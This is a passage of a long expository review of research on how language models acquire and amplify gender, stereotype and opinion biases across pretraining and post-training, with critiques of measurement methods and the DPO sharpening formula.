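Counting words near job titles assumes that a model's bias comes from associations between particular words and a gender. In *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested models on sentences with hardly any such associations.

They took their word counts from the Pile, a public corpus on which several of the models had been trained. For each word w, they compared how strongly it goes with "she" and with "he", using a standard measure called pointwise mutual information. The difference between the two simplifies to

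δ(w) = log [count of w near "she" / count of w near "he"] − log [frequency of "she" / frequency of "he"].

A word scores zero if it appears near "she" and "he" in the same proportion as the two pronouns appear in the corpus overall. The researchers chose 500 words with scores near zero and had GPT-3.5 use them in sentences that make sense with either pronoun. They also filtered the pronoun tests WinoBias and Winogender, keeping only sentences in which no word had a high score.

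They then computed the probability that each of 28 models gave to the "he" version and the "she" version of every sentence. If one version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other, they counted the model as having a preference. For "We appreciate that [he/she]'s here", 22 of the 28 models preferred "he". Across the test sets, the models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences. Bigger models were not consistently more neutral, and removing the strongly gendered words from the test made little difference to the results.

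So models can favour one gender even when no word in the sentence is closely tied to it. This doesn't show that their preferences go beyond the training text, because the word scores adjust for how common each pronoun is overall. If "he" were twice as common as "she" in the corpus, a word with a score of zero would appear near "he" twice as often as near "she". A model that reproduced the text exactly might then give the "he" version of a sentence twice the probability, and the test would count this as a preference.

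Small associations can also add up. Seven words that each multiply the odds of "he" by only 1.1 would together multiply them by 1.95, if their effects were independent. The filter checks only the most strongly gendered word in a sentence, so a sentence containing all seven would pass.

An overall preference for "he" can't be the whole explanation, because the direction of OLMo 7B's preference depended on the kind of sentence. On the filtered WinoBias sentences it favoured "he", with the share of sentences showing a male preference exceeding the share showing a female one by 72 points. On the shortest of the newly written sentences it favoured "she" by 48 points. The Pile is only a stand-in for OLMo's actual training data, Dolma, but models trained on the Pile itself were also far from neutral. Belem and colleagues looked for a hidden pattern in the sentences and found no obvious one.

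If a model leans toward men in some kinds of sentences and toward women in others, it has no single gender bias to compare with its training text. The result of the OLMo comparison therefore depends on which sentences the researcher chooses.

### How much of the amplification comes from the comparison

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* shows how large this problem can be with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Amplification, measured as the increase in distance from an even split, at first appeared to be 12.57 points. The researchers then made the training captions and test prompts more alike, one step at a time, to see how much of it would remain.

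People often mention gender in a caption when it is unusual for the job. Among the training images of mechanics, captions stated the gender in 68% of those showing women and 30% of those showing men. When the researchers left out these captions to match the prompts, the amplification fell to 8.66 points. It fell to 4.35 when they also chose the captions closest in wording to the prompts, and finally to 0.68 when they used the training captions themselves as prompts. This removed about 95% of the original effect without any change to the model.

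Part of this objection clearly applies to OLMo. Writers say "male nurse" for the same reason they say "female mechanic", and Thaler and colleagues count "male" as a male word. Sentences with "male nurse" therefore make nursing look less female in Dolma than it would in sentences that don't specify the nurse's gender. The base model's prompts, such as "The nurse works", don't specify it.

The researchers also counted gender differently for Dolma and for the models. For Dolma, they counted words within sentences, including words about other people. For the models, they classified whole texts and discarded those that mentioned both genders. These methods can give different results even for identical texts. Suppose each text contains one pronoun for a nurse, who is a woman 80% of the time, and one for somebody else, who is equally likely to be a man or a woman. Counting the pronouns gives a female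 share of 65%, the average of 80% and 50%. If we discard the texts with both genders, 40% of the original texts remain with only female pronouns and 10% with only male ones, which gives a female share of 80%. The 15-point difference comes entirely from the counting method.

Bommasani and Liang's check on Wikipedia gives some idea of how large this effect might be. In their eight-word test, counting understated the lean that readers saw by about 0.1 on average, which is as large as the gap between Dolma (0.25) and OLMo's base model (0.35). The error and the gap come from different corpora and word lists, so we can't subtract one from the other. But an error of this size in the Dolma count could explain the whole gap.

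The score can also rise through chance alone. If a perfectly balanced model writes ten usable texts about a job, the female share will differ from 0.5 by an average of 0.12. Thaler and colleagues averaged their model scores over prompts and decoding settings. If they computed a separate score for each combination, with at most 50 texts in each and fewer after the discards, chance would have inflated the models' scores much more than Dolma's. Chance wouldn't bias the average change in women's share, so the fall of 8.5 points is better evidence than the rise in the score from 0.25 to 0.35.

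Another weakness of comparing the base model with the two later versions is that their prompts differed. The base model had to continue sentences like "The nurse works", whereas the SFT and Instruct models answered requests like "Describe a specific person who is a nurse." Thaler and colleagues had a good reason for this, since a base model doesn't reliably follow requests, but as a result the rise in women's share could come from post-training, the new wording or both. Wording made a large difference in the Stable Diffusion study, where "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. The OLMo 3 results make it more likely that post-training caused much of the rise, but not that it caused all 27 points.

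A better test would take real Dolma sentences that mention a job, cut them off before the first gendered word, and have the base model finish them. The researcher could then count the original endings and the model's endings in the same way. None of these studies ran this test, which would be equivalent to using the training captions as prompts. The closest is the GPT-2 experiment, which let the model choose its own subjects and counted both sets of texts in the same way. It found no amplification in the generated text. The case that base models write with more gender bias than their pretraining text is therefore weak at present, but the evidence comes from two fairly old, small models and doesn't rule it out.

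### Writing is not deciding

These studies measured what models write or the probability they assign to a sentence. None had a model choose between people. Greedy decoding could still turn a small bias in a model's writing into a consistent choice.

For an occupation with the average lean in Dolma, 25% women and 75% men, the OLMo figures imply that the base model would write about women 15% of the time. If it then had to name one gender for an unknown worker, greedy decoding would reduce that to 0%. The model would account for 10 of the 25 points lost between the training text and the decision, and the decoding for the other 15.

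Most people use post-trained models, and in those the direction of the bias may change as well. In an occupation where the Instruct model writes about women 70% of the time, compared with 24% in Dolma, the model would name a woman every time under greedy decoding. Its decisions would be more lopsided than the pretraining text, but in favour of women instead of men.

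## When in training the bias appears

The OLMo comparison used a finished base model and two later versions, so it couldn't show when in pretraining the bias arose. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 of them. Most came from OLMo 2, a successor to OLMo 7B, and from Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile. (Labels such as 1B and 410M give the number of adjustable values in a model, here one billion and 410 million.)

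In one study, bias rose early in pretraining and changed little afterwards. An older experiment with Pythia suggests that the bias changed little because the training text stayed the same, and that different text could still have changed it late in training.

### Which of two sentences is more probable

Yahia and colleagues used two public sets of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106). In each pair, one sentence fits a stereotype and the other goes against it. Some pairs change the group, as in "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". Others keep the group and change the description, as in a pair where Italy is full of "lazy people" in one sentence and "diligent people" in the other.

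The researchers compute the probability the model gives to each sentence, rather than asking it a question. They adjust for length and count how often the stereotyped sentence is more probable. A score of 50% means no overall preference, so the baseline is equal treatment.

The score doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A model scores 100% if it assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in every pair, whether that probability is very slightly higher or a thousand times higher.

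A score of 50% isn't quite neutral. Before any training, OLMo 2 1B scored 46% on CrowS-Pairs overall and only 21% on the pairs about religion, probably because of the length adjustment. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so a long word that counts as one token gets a higher probability per letter than a short one. If "Christian" and "Muslim" are one token each, the sentence with "Christian" is rated more probable. Some of the early rise in the score may therefore come from this effect fading, and the part of the rise above 50% is better evidence of a stereotype.

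Results for individual pairs are also unreliable. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) reworded English test items, more than half of them from StereoSet, intending to keep their meaning. Ten models kept the same preference on only about 70% of the items, when chance alone would give a little over half. The average score hardly moved, so averages over many pairs are much more trustworthy than the result for any one pair.

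### An early rise and a long plateau

These are the CrowS-Pairs scores for OLMo 2 1B.

| Point in training | Step | Stereotyped sentence more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 46.1% |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 10,000 | 54.9% |
| 7% of pretraining | 130,000 | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 1,907,359 | 59.7% |
| After SFT | | 59.1% |
| After all post-training | | 59.7% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the score's rise during pretraining came in the first 7% of tokens. That is still about 270 billion tokens, almost as many as in Pythia's entire training. The score's margin of error is about 2.4 points either way, so most of the later changes are too small to interpret.

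Some types of bias changed more during post-training. The score for race fell from 60% to 56%, and the score for gender rose from 62% to 66%. Yahia and colleagues call these shifts minor. That is fair for the overall score, but a developer who cares about one group would want to know about them.

The bias score rose at about the same time as the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage. The researchers suggest that both come from the model learning which words tend to appear together. This is plausible, but two quantities that both rise early and then level off will correlate even if they are unrelated.

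### Words that appear together more often than chance predicts

To test their explanation, the researchers compared each model's preferences with its own pretraining text. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures whether two words appear together more often than they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))].

Suppose a corpus has a million passages, with "nurse" in 2,000 of them and "gentle" in 5,000. If the words were unrelated, "gentle" would appear in about 0.5% of the passages with "nurse", which is 10 passages. If they actually appear together in 40, the PMI is log₂(40/10), or 2. A PMI of zero means that the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and each additional point doubles that frequency.

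Now suppose "rude" appears in 1,000 passages. We would expect two of them to contain "nurse" by chance, but only one does, so the PMI is −1. That is 3 lower than the PMI for "gentle", so the text favours "the nurse was gentle" over "the nurse was rude" even after allowing for "gentle" being more common.

Yahia and colleagues computed this difference for the test pairs from word counts in large samples of the pretraining text, treating two words as appearing together if they were within 40 words of each other. They then checked whether the model most favoured the stereotype in the same pairs as the text did, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

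There was no such link before training, but from about step 2,000 it was consistently positive for both models and both sets of pairs. For OLMo 2 1B, step 2,000 is only 0.1% of the way through pretraining. Its overall CrowS-Pairs score was still below 50% then, so its preferences had begun to follow the text before the average showed any stereotype. The link then strengthened quickly and lasted through post-training.

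This is direct evidence that models are more stereotyped where their training text is more stereotyped, which many studies only assume. But like Kotek and colleagues' correlations, it can't show amplification. Suppose the text favours the stereotype by factors of 2 and 4 in two pairs. A model that favours it by 1.1 and 1.2 ranks the pairs in the same order as one that favours it by 10 and 100, even though only the second amplifies the bias.

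The correlation doesn't prove that these word pairings caused the preferences either. A count of nearby words doesn't distinguish "nurses are gentle" from "nurses are not gentle", and texts that often pair the words may differ in other ways that the model also learns from. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the suspected cause and see whether the preferences change.

### Ten seeds and 25 training texts

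Researchers can change the random seed, a number that determines a model's initial values and the order of its training text. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) had trained Pythia models repeatedly with different seeds. Yahia and colleagues scored ten versions of Pythia 410M.

The runs had similar overall scores, from 49% to 53% on CrowS-Pairs and from 57% to 60% on StereoSet. The two lowest CrowS-Pairs scores came from runs that van der Wal and colleagues had already identified as outliers because of spikes in training error. Without those two runs, the CrowS-Pairs range halves to two points.

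Scores for physical appearance varied far more, from 46% to 65%. Yahia and colleagues take this 19-point spread as a sign that overall scores can hide large differences in particular types of bias. But CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about appearance, so 19 points is about 14 pairs. The scores had a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and it would have been 5.8 if each model had decided every pair by tossing a coin weighted 57 to 43. The spread may therefore show mostly that 72 pairs are too few to measure this bias. Van der Wal and colleagues similarly attributed the large variation between seeds on their own gender tests to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias.

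The researchers also compared 25 models with the same design but different pretraining texts. Scores ranged from 52% to 60% on CrowS-Pairs, a wider spread than chance would explain, and from 59% to 64% on StereoSet. The choice of text therefore matters, but none of these ordinary mixtures removed the preference for stereotypes on both tests.

The effects were hard to predict. Leaving out Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by an automated quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, and only one model was trained on each text, so I would not rely on any single comparison.

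### Moving values between a base model and its assistant

Changing a model's internal values while it runs is another way to test for causes. Yahia and colleagues did this with a technique called activation patching. It works on a model's internal representations, the numbers that each layer computes for every word. The researchers ran each sentence three times:

1. They ran it normally and recorded these numbers.
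2. They added random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", so that the model could no longer read it properly.
3. They kept the noise but restored the original numbers at one word and one layer, to see how much of the model's preference returned.

For gender in OLMo 2 1B, the stereotyped sentence averaged 0.241 higher in log probability per token. The noise cut this advantage to 0.145. Restoring the numbers for the group word at the first layer recovered 70% of the drop.

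The researchers then swapped the models' numbers, restoring the base model's numbers in the post-trained model and the reverse. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, this worked about as well as using the model's own numbers. They conclude that post-training leaves the internal basis of the bias largely intact. The result fits that conclusion but isn't very surprising, because the numbers had barely changed. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of numbers point in exactly the same direction, the base and post-trained versions scored between 0.987 and 0.9999.

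The experiment also casts doubt on the sentence pairs as a measure of stereotyping. In the gender example, 60% of the preference remained after the noise obscured the group. Some trace of the word may have survived, but the model may also assign a higher probability to one description regardless of the group. For example, "lazy people" could be a likelier phrase than "diligent people" whatever the country. Across all the models and types of bias, the noise removed between 29% and 85% of the preference, so part of what these tests count as stereotyping may have little to do with the group.

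Patching shows which internal values produce a preference in a trained model. It doesn't show which text put them there.

### Swapping pronouns near the end of training

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the last 7% of pretraining for four Pythia models, using the same text in the same order but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also repeated the last 21% this way. They compared each retrained model with the same model trained on the original text, so only the pronouns could explain a difference.

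The models were tested on a version of WinoBias rewritten as a choice between two pronouns. For example, the model read a sentence about a mover and a librarian and had to say whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". Stereotyped answers became less common in all four models. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Bias scores on the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs also fell, and the models' general language ability hardly declined.

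This is much stronger evidence of a cause than the correlation with PMI, and it involves an actual choice. It is less clear what it shows about stereotypes. The researchers removed the masculine pronouns instead of balancing them with feminine ones, which could make a model answer "her" more often for every job. On a test with equal numbers of typically male and typically female jobs, a model that always answered "her" would score 50% and look unbiased. But a general shift toward "her" couldn't push the score below 50%, so it doesn't fully explain the largest model's result.

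The experiment also shows that a bias that appears early need not be hard to change later. The pronoun swap altered the bias in the last 7% of pretraining, long after it would have levelled off. This weakens one reason Yahia and colleagues give for concluding that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining, which is that bias appears early and then stays stable. OLMo 2's score probably stayed flat because the later text had much the same associations as the earlier text. Its post-training may have left the score unchanged because nobody designed it to change these preferences.

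### Cognitive biases and fine-tuning

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by combining the two stages in different pairings. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Only a few of the 32, such as stereotyping, concern groups of people. They compared the model's answers with its answer to a neutral version of the same question.

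They took two base models, OLMo 7B and T5-11B, and two sets of example answers for SFT. They trained each model on each set three times, with different seeds, and compared the models' patterns across all 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same SFT examples. The average distance between two models' patterns was 12% greater when their pretraining differed than when it was the same, but only 4% greater when their SFT examples differed. They found the same ordering in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

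So pretraining mattered more, but neither factor separated the models cleanly. The two base models also differ in design and size, so the effect attributed to pretraining here doesn't come only from the text. The main experiment used a form of SFT that takes less compute and adjusts a model less freely, which may have understated the effect SFT can have.

One of the biases is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one version of the test for this bias, scored from −1 to 1, both base models were close to zero. After their original SFT, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When the researchers swapped the SFT examples, most models kept the direction associated with their base model. Pretraining therefore seems to have influenced the direction of the bias, while SFT made it much larger.

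### Stable scores and changing choices

A model's score on sentence pairs can stay flat while its writing changes a lot. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, the odds that OLMo 3 would make a character a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after SFT, 2.8 times after DPO and 3.1 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning. If the base model made the character a woman half the time for a given occupation, the final model would do so 76% of the time. Carpenters were still far less likely than secretaries to be women.

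These results come from different models and tests, but they needn't conflict. A general shift towards women makes a model's portrayal of secretaries more stereotypical and its portrayal of carpenters less so. These changes can cancel out on a test that balances such cases. The same problem arises with hiring, where the direction of bias has reversed in ways no one would expect from a stable sentence-pair score.

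Yahia and colleagues tried to measure choices directly with a multiple-choice test called BBQ. One question describes a janitor and a scientist talking about their careers and asks who failed classes in high school. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. Early checkpoints often couldn't give a valid answer. The 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2 strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training. Because BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers evenly across the letters, a model that always picks the same letter gets a bias score near zero, even if it has learned the stereotypes.

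## Training models on known mixtures of opinion

The pronoun swap in Pythia showed that changing the training text changes a model's choices, but the experiment included only one change. To test whether a model's choices are more skewed than its training text, a researcher can skew the text by different known amounts and measure the choices each time. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for post-training in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* Their main experiment used answers to opinion surveys instead of decisions about people, but its baseline was the post-training text itself, which few studies of decisions can measure.

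When the models answered directly, their answers to questions covered in training leaned further than the text did. Much of this probably comes from recording only each model's top answer. Some comes from the training method, and the mathematics of that effect is well understood.

### Eleven mixtures, five kinds of training

The questions come from surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. On many of the party questions, Democrats and Republicans chose each option in similar proportions, so "the Democratic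 answer" here means only the most common answer among Democrats.

Half of the questions went into training, each in 25 wordings, which made 2,500 examples for party. The researchers then produced eleven versions of this text with the same questions, raising the share of examples with the Democratic answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

The experiments used three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Before training, these models picked the first option on at least about 95% of the questions, so their answers could not be used to measure opinions. Every training run began with SFT. Some runs stopped there, and others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. The last stage used a lopsided mixture, and any earlier stages used an even one.

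Each method uses the mixture differently. If 60% of the text is Democratic, SFT trains the model to imitate the Democratic answer in 60% of the examples. DPO includes both answers in every pair and marks the Democratic one as better in 60% of the pairs. In GRPO, the model writes eight answers to a question, and the software rewards those that match a target, which is the Democratic answer 60% of the time.

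### How far the answers leaned

The agreement score is the number of Democratic answers divided by the total number of Democratic and Republican answers. The amplification score is how far the agreement score goes past the Democratic share of the training mixture, in the direction the mixture already leans.

After SFT on 60% Democratic text, for example, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72. Almost all its answers matched one group or the other, so it gave the Democratic answer to about 72 of the 100 covered questions. The amplification is 0.72 − 0.60, or 12 points. With 40% Democratic text, its score was 0.26, an amplification of 14 points towards Republicans.

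A 90% mixture leaves room for only 10 points of amplification. The highest possible average score across the eight mixtures that lean one way but aren't completely one-sided is 25 points. This table averages the results over the three models and the three pairs of groups.

| Training | Amplification, covered questions | Amplification, uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
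| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and training amplified the mixture. Adding up to five times as many general knowledge questions to the SFT text reduced the amplification only slightly. Amplification also appeared when training started from models that already followed instructions.

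On questions the training text did not cover, the models' answers leaned the same way as the text, but less strongly on average. The answers followed the mixture between about 30% and 70% and levelled off outside that range.

### Recording only the top answer

Liu and colleagues counted only the option that each model rated most probable, which is greedy decoding. A model that had learned a 60 to 40 split on every question would then give the Democratic answer to all 100. However, each question has only 25 wordings, so if the researchers assigned answers to wordings at random, the split would vary between questions, and the Democratic answer would be the more common one for about 85. Llama gave it for 72, so greedy decoding is more than enough to explain the amplification after SFT.

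The researchers reject this explanation. When they repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities, amplification shrank but did not disappear. It shrank most after SFT. However, their new score compares a model with the groups' actual survey answers, and it can show amplification where there is none. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans say yes to a question. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60%, the same as its frequency in the training text, matches the Democrats perfectly. Its agreement score is then 1.0 instead of 0.6.

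The models' confidence is better evidence. On a scale from 0 (all options equally probable) to 1 (certainty), models trained on an even mixture averaged less than 0.25 after SFT, as they should if they were imitating evenly divided text. Adding DPO raised the average to about 0.7, even though the DPO examples favoured neither side.

### How preference training sharpens a majority

DPO is a shortcut for an older method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers from these comparisons, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it close to a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. Training aims to maximise

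average reward − β × (distance from the reference model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty, and the distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The probabilities that maximise this have a known form:

new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × e^(reward/β).

The reward model is fitted so that, for two answers A and B, the odds that a person prefers A are e raised to the difference between their rewards. If a share p of people prefer A, those odds are p/(1 − p). Substituting this gives

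new odds of A = reference odds of A × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also states this result, writing the probability as proportional to the reference probability times the preference share raised to the power 1/β. The paper shows that it holds for both RLHF and DPO.

Suppose that 60% of people prefer A, so the preference odds are 1.5, and that the reference model rates the two answers equally. With β = 1, the trained model's odds are also 1.5, and it gives A 60% of the time. With β = 0.5, the odds are 1.5², or 2.25, and it gives A 69% of the time. With β = 0.1, they are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and it gives A about 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of people prefer A, a model trained with β = 0.1 gives A 99.9999% of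 the time.

If the reference model favors neither answer, this is mathematically the same as lowering the temperature to β. But the sharpening is now part of the model, so sampling answers from it no longer recovers the original 60 to 40 split.

A β of 1 is not enough to avoid the problem. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that, at that setting, the trained model matches people's preferences only if the reference model favors neither option. If the reference model has learned a 60 to 40 lean toward A from its text, and people also prefer A by 60 to 40, training counts the lean twice. The odds of A become 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, so the trained model gives A a probability of 69%.

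In Xiao and colleagues' extreme case, the reference model already gives one answer nearly all the probability. If it gives A 99%, and 60% of people prefer B, the new odds of A are 99 × 0.4/0.6, or 66 to 1, so the model still gives A 98.5% of the time. They call this kind of outcome "preference collapse". In their experiments with Llama 2 7B, the reference model's relative probabilities for two randomly generated answers were often close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect this is partly due to differences in length, since every extra word lowers an answer's probability.

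These formulas describe where training would end if it ran perfectly. Real training stops earlier, which Xiao and colleagues note reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Sharpening can also be useful when raters disagree because of noise, since a model that follows the majority then makes fewer mistakes. In one dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and much of that disagreement was probably noise.

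### Removing a preference

The formula also predicts that DPO on an even mixture won't remove a preference the model already has. If p is 0.5, the preference odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the reference odds don't change.

Liu and colleagues found roughly this when they used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama, with agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and then trained each version further on every mixture. A second round of SFT on a nearly even mixture brought all eleven back to balance, but DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they had started. For the version trained only on Republican answers, DPO needed about 70% Democratic examples to reach balance. With their β of 0.1, the formula gives 61% if that model favored Republican answers 99 to 1, and 67% if it favored them 999 to 1.

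GRPO could not shift that version, which kept giving mostly Republican answers even when the software rewarded only Democratic ones. GRPO learns from differences in reward among the eight answers the model writes. If all eight are Republican, they all earn zero, and there is no difference to learn from.

This casts doubt on the low amplification of the paths that ended in GRPO. Liu and colleagues used no penalty for diverging from the reference model in GRPO, so the formula above doesn't apply. Xiao and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the best policy is to give the majority answer every time, even if the majority is only 51%. Unlimited training should therefore have produced the most amplification, not the least.

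A more likely explanation is that GRPO barely changed some of these models. They had started the last stage evenly balanced, and a model that stays near 50% scores low on amplification. Training with DPO and then GRPO amplified least, and old preferences were also hardest to remove on this path. When the earlier stages had used lopsided text, four of the eleven versions of Llama, five of Qwen and eight of OLMo never reached balance on it, whatever the final mixture.

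Models on this path were also very confident, with an average above 0.85 for every mixture. A model can be certain about each question and still have a balanced score if it takes the Democratic side on half of the questions and the Republican side on the other half. So low amplification across many questions doesn't mean that the model reflects both opinions on any one of them.

Models with balanced scores can also differ in how easily their answers change, depending on their training history. The researchers tried to push finished models towards the other group's answers, for instance by telling them to ignore the question and give a particular number. On the two-stage paths, this flipped 58% of the relevant answers in models that had been neutral throughout, but only 5% to 7% in models that had started with a clear preference and ended up neutral.

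The preferences also passed to other models. A trained Llama, the teacher, answered 5,000 ordinary questions that didn't ask for an opinion, such as school maths problems, and a smaller student model learned from its answers. Students of teachers with opposite preferences differed in the same direction as the teachers, but only slightly. The teachers' agreement scores were 63 points apart on covered questions, while the students' were between 1.5 and 5.6 points apart on average.

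### Reasoning before answering

In a second version of the experiment, the models wrote their reasoning before choosing. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote an argument of 60 to 120 words for each assigned answer. For GRPO, the models wrote their own arguments.

Reasoning removed most of the amplification. On covered questions, the models' choices stayed close to the mixture, so text with 70% Democratic answers produced roughly 70% Democratic choices. For the two paths ending in DPO, the lean was on average slightly weaker than in the text. On uncovered questions, the mixture had less influence than when the models answered directly.

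It isn't clear why. The models' confidence in the final answer was close to 1 for every mixture, so they were not more hesitant. One possible explanation is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step and so may not reach the most probable conclusion in a long text. Suppose a model's arguments would reach the Democratic answer 60% of the time, with that 60% split evenly among three opening words, while the Republican arguments all share one opening word. That word has a probability of 40%, against 20% for each of the others, so greedy decoding starts on the Republican argument. Over many questions, such accidents of wording could act somewhat like a random draw and bring the choices back towards 60 to 40.

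If this is right, reasoning makes a model's answers vary more from question to question without making the model fairer on any single question. The result also comes from small models, most of which learned from arguments written on request. Commercial reasoning models, which learn to reason through much longer reinforcement learning, may behave differently.

### Outputs narrower than their source

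Sharpening should also make a model's free writing less varied than the text it learned from. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) looked for this in book reviews in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*. They collected ten Goodreads reviews for each of 742 books, had models write up to ten reviews of each book, and used a classifier to label every review as positive or negative. They counted the books whose reviews were almost all positive, with an average above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

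In the human reviews, 2.8% of the books reached this level. The figure was 5.9% for the base model Llama 2 13B, 44.7% for Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 trained with SFT, and 82.1% for Llama 2 Chat, whose post-training included RLHF. It was 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The base model was close to the human reviews, as expected from the mathematics of pretraining, and the narrowing appeared with post-training.

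The baseline stands in for the training text, which very likely included Goodreads reviews, though the researchers couldn't confirm this. Narrowing also differs somewhat from amplification, because outputs can become more uniform without moving further in the direction the source already leaned. Raters may simply like enthusiastic reviews. In programming, the same tendency helped. The models' solutions were more alike than people's but more than twice as likely to be correct.

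Simple remedies worked poorly. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person reduced its figure from 82.1% to 58.1%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 with no other limit on word choice left only about half of its reviews readable. Slocum and colleagues found a similar loss of quality and propose changing the training instead. Their method splits the penalty into a part that keeps the model close to the reference model and a part that rewards variety, so a developer can preserve minority answers without raising the temperature of each word.

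The more recent *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) also points to post-training, describing it as the cause of narrowing that earlier research has identified most consistently. The paper compares base and post-trained models from eight families by asking each for solutions to climate change. Both kinds of model answer identical prompts, so the comparison isolates post-training well, but it doesn't measure whether the base models had already lost some of the variety in their pretraining text.

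### From survey answers to decisions about people

When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the survey options, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too. Models trained on mainly Democratic answers now tended to choose Republican ones. They had apparently learned more about which numbers to give than about which views to express, so "value preference" is a doubtful name for what they learned. Their answers can still be compared with the training text, because the researchers knew how often each number appeared there.

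The researchers also tested the trained models on yes-or-no decisions about individuals, in 70 scenarios that varied the person's age, gender and race. They measured bias against a baseline of equal treatment. The effects were small. On average, a demographic trait would have shifted a 50% chance of a favourable decision by less than two percentage points. The effects changed somewhat with the opinion mixture, mainly when nearly all the text came from one group, but in no consistent direction. A lean in survey answers therefore didn't lead to a predictable bias for or against anyone.

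Reasoning didn't reduce bias here either. When the prompt stated the person's traits, those traits influenced the decisions of models trained to reason slightly more than those of models trained to answer directly. The increase was tiny, but the result doesn't support the idea that reasoning generally reduces bias.

These results don't show what would happen if a model were trained on decisions about people, such as an employer's past hiring records in which one group was chosen more often. Each applicant would be new to the model, as the uncovered questions were, which suggests that it would favor that group less than the employer did. But signs of gender or ethnicity would recur in thousands of records, much as the covered questions recurred in 25 wordings, which suggests that it would favor the group more.

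The sharpening formula carries over more directly, because it applies to any two answers. If 60% of raters preferred a story in which the nurse is a woman to an otherwise identical one in which the nurse is a man, a model fully trained with DPO at β = 0.1 would make the nurse a woman 98% of the time, assuming the reference model wrote both versions equally often. This sharpening might help explain how a modest difference between preferred and rejected answers could have moved OLMo's Instruct version so far towards women. But raters usually compare answers that also differ in accuracy, length and style, and when one answer is clearly better, a slight preference about the nurse's gender would seldom decide their choice.

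## Biased decisions by models that reject prejudice when asked

Many models now avoid prejudice when a question openly invites it. On BBQ, the multiple-choice test that small OLMo models could barely answer, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that there wasn't enough information. It also treated groups almost equally in a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both results and shows that the same model was biased when asked less directly.

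Researchers call a bias covert or implicit if it appears only in indirect tests like these. Hofmann and colleagues suggested race only through a speaker's dialect. Bai and colleagues named the groups but asked for choices that don't look like discrimination. Both teams compared the models' decisions with equal treatment, and neither measured the training text.

### One message in two dialects

Linguists have long studied attitudes to dialects by playing people recordings in two dialects and asking what the speakers are like. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method, called the matched guise, to text. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

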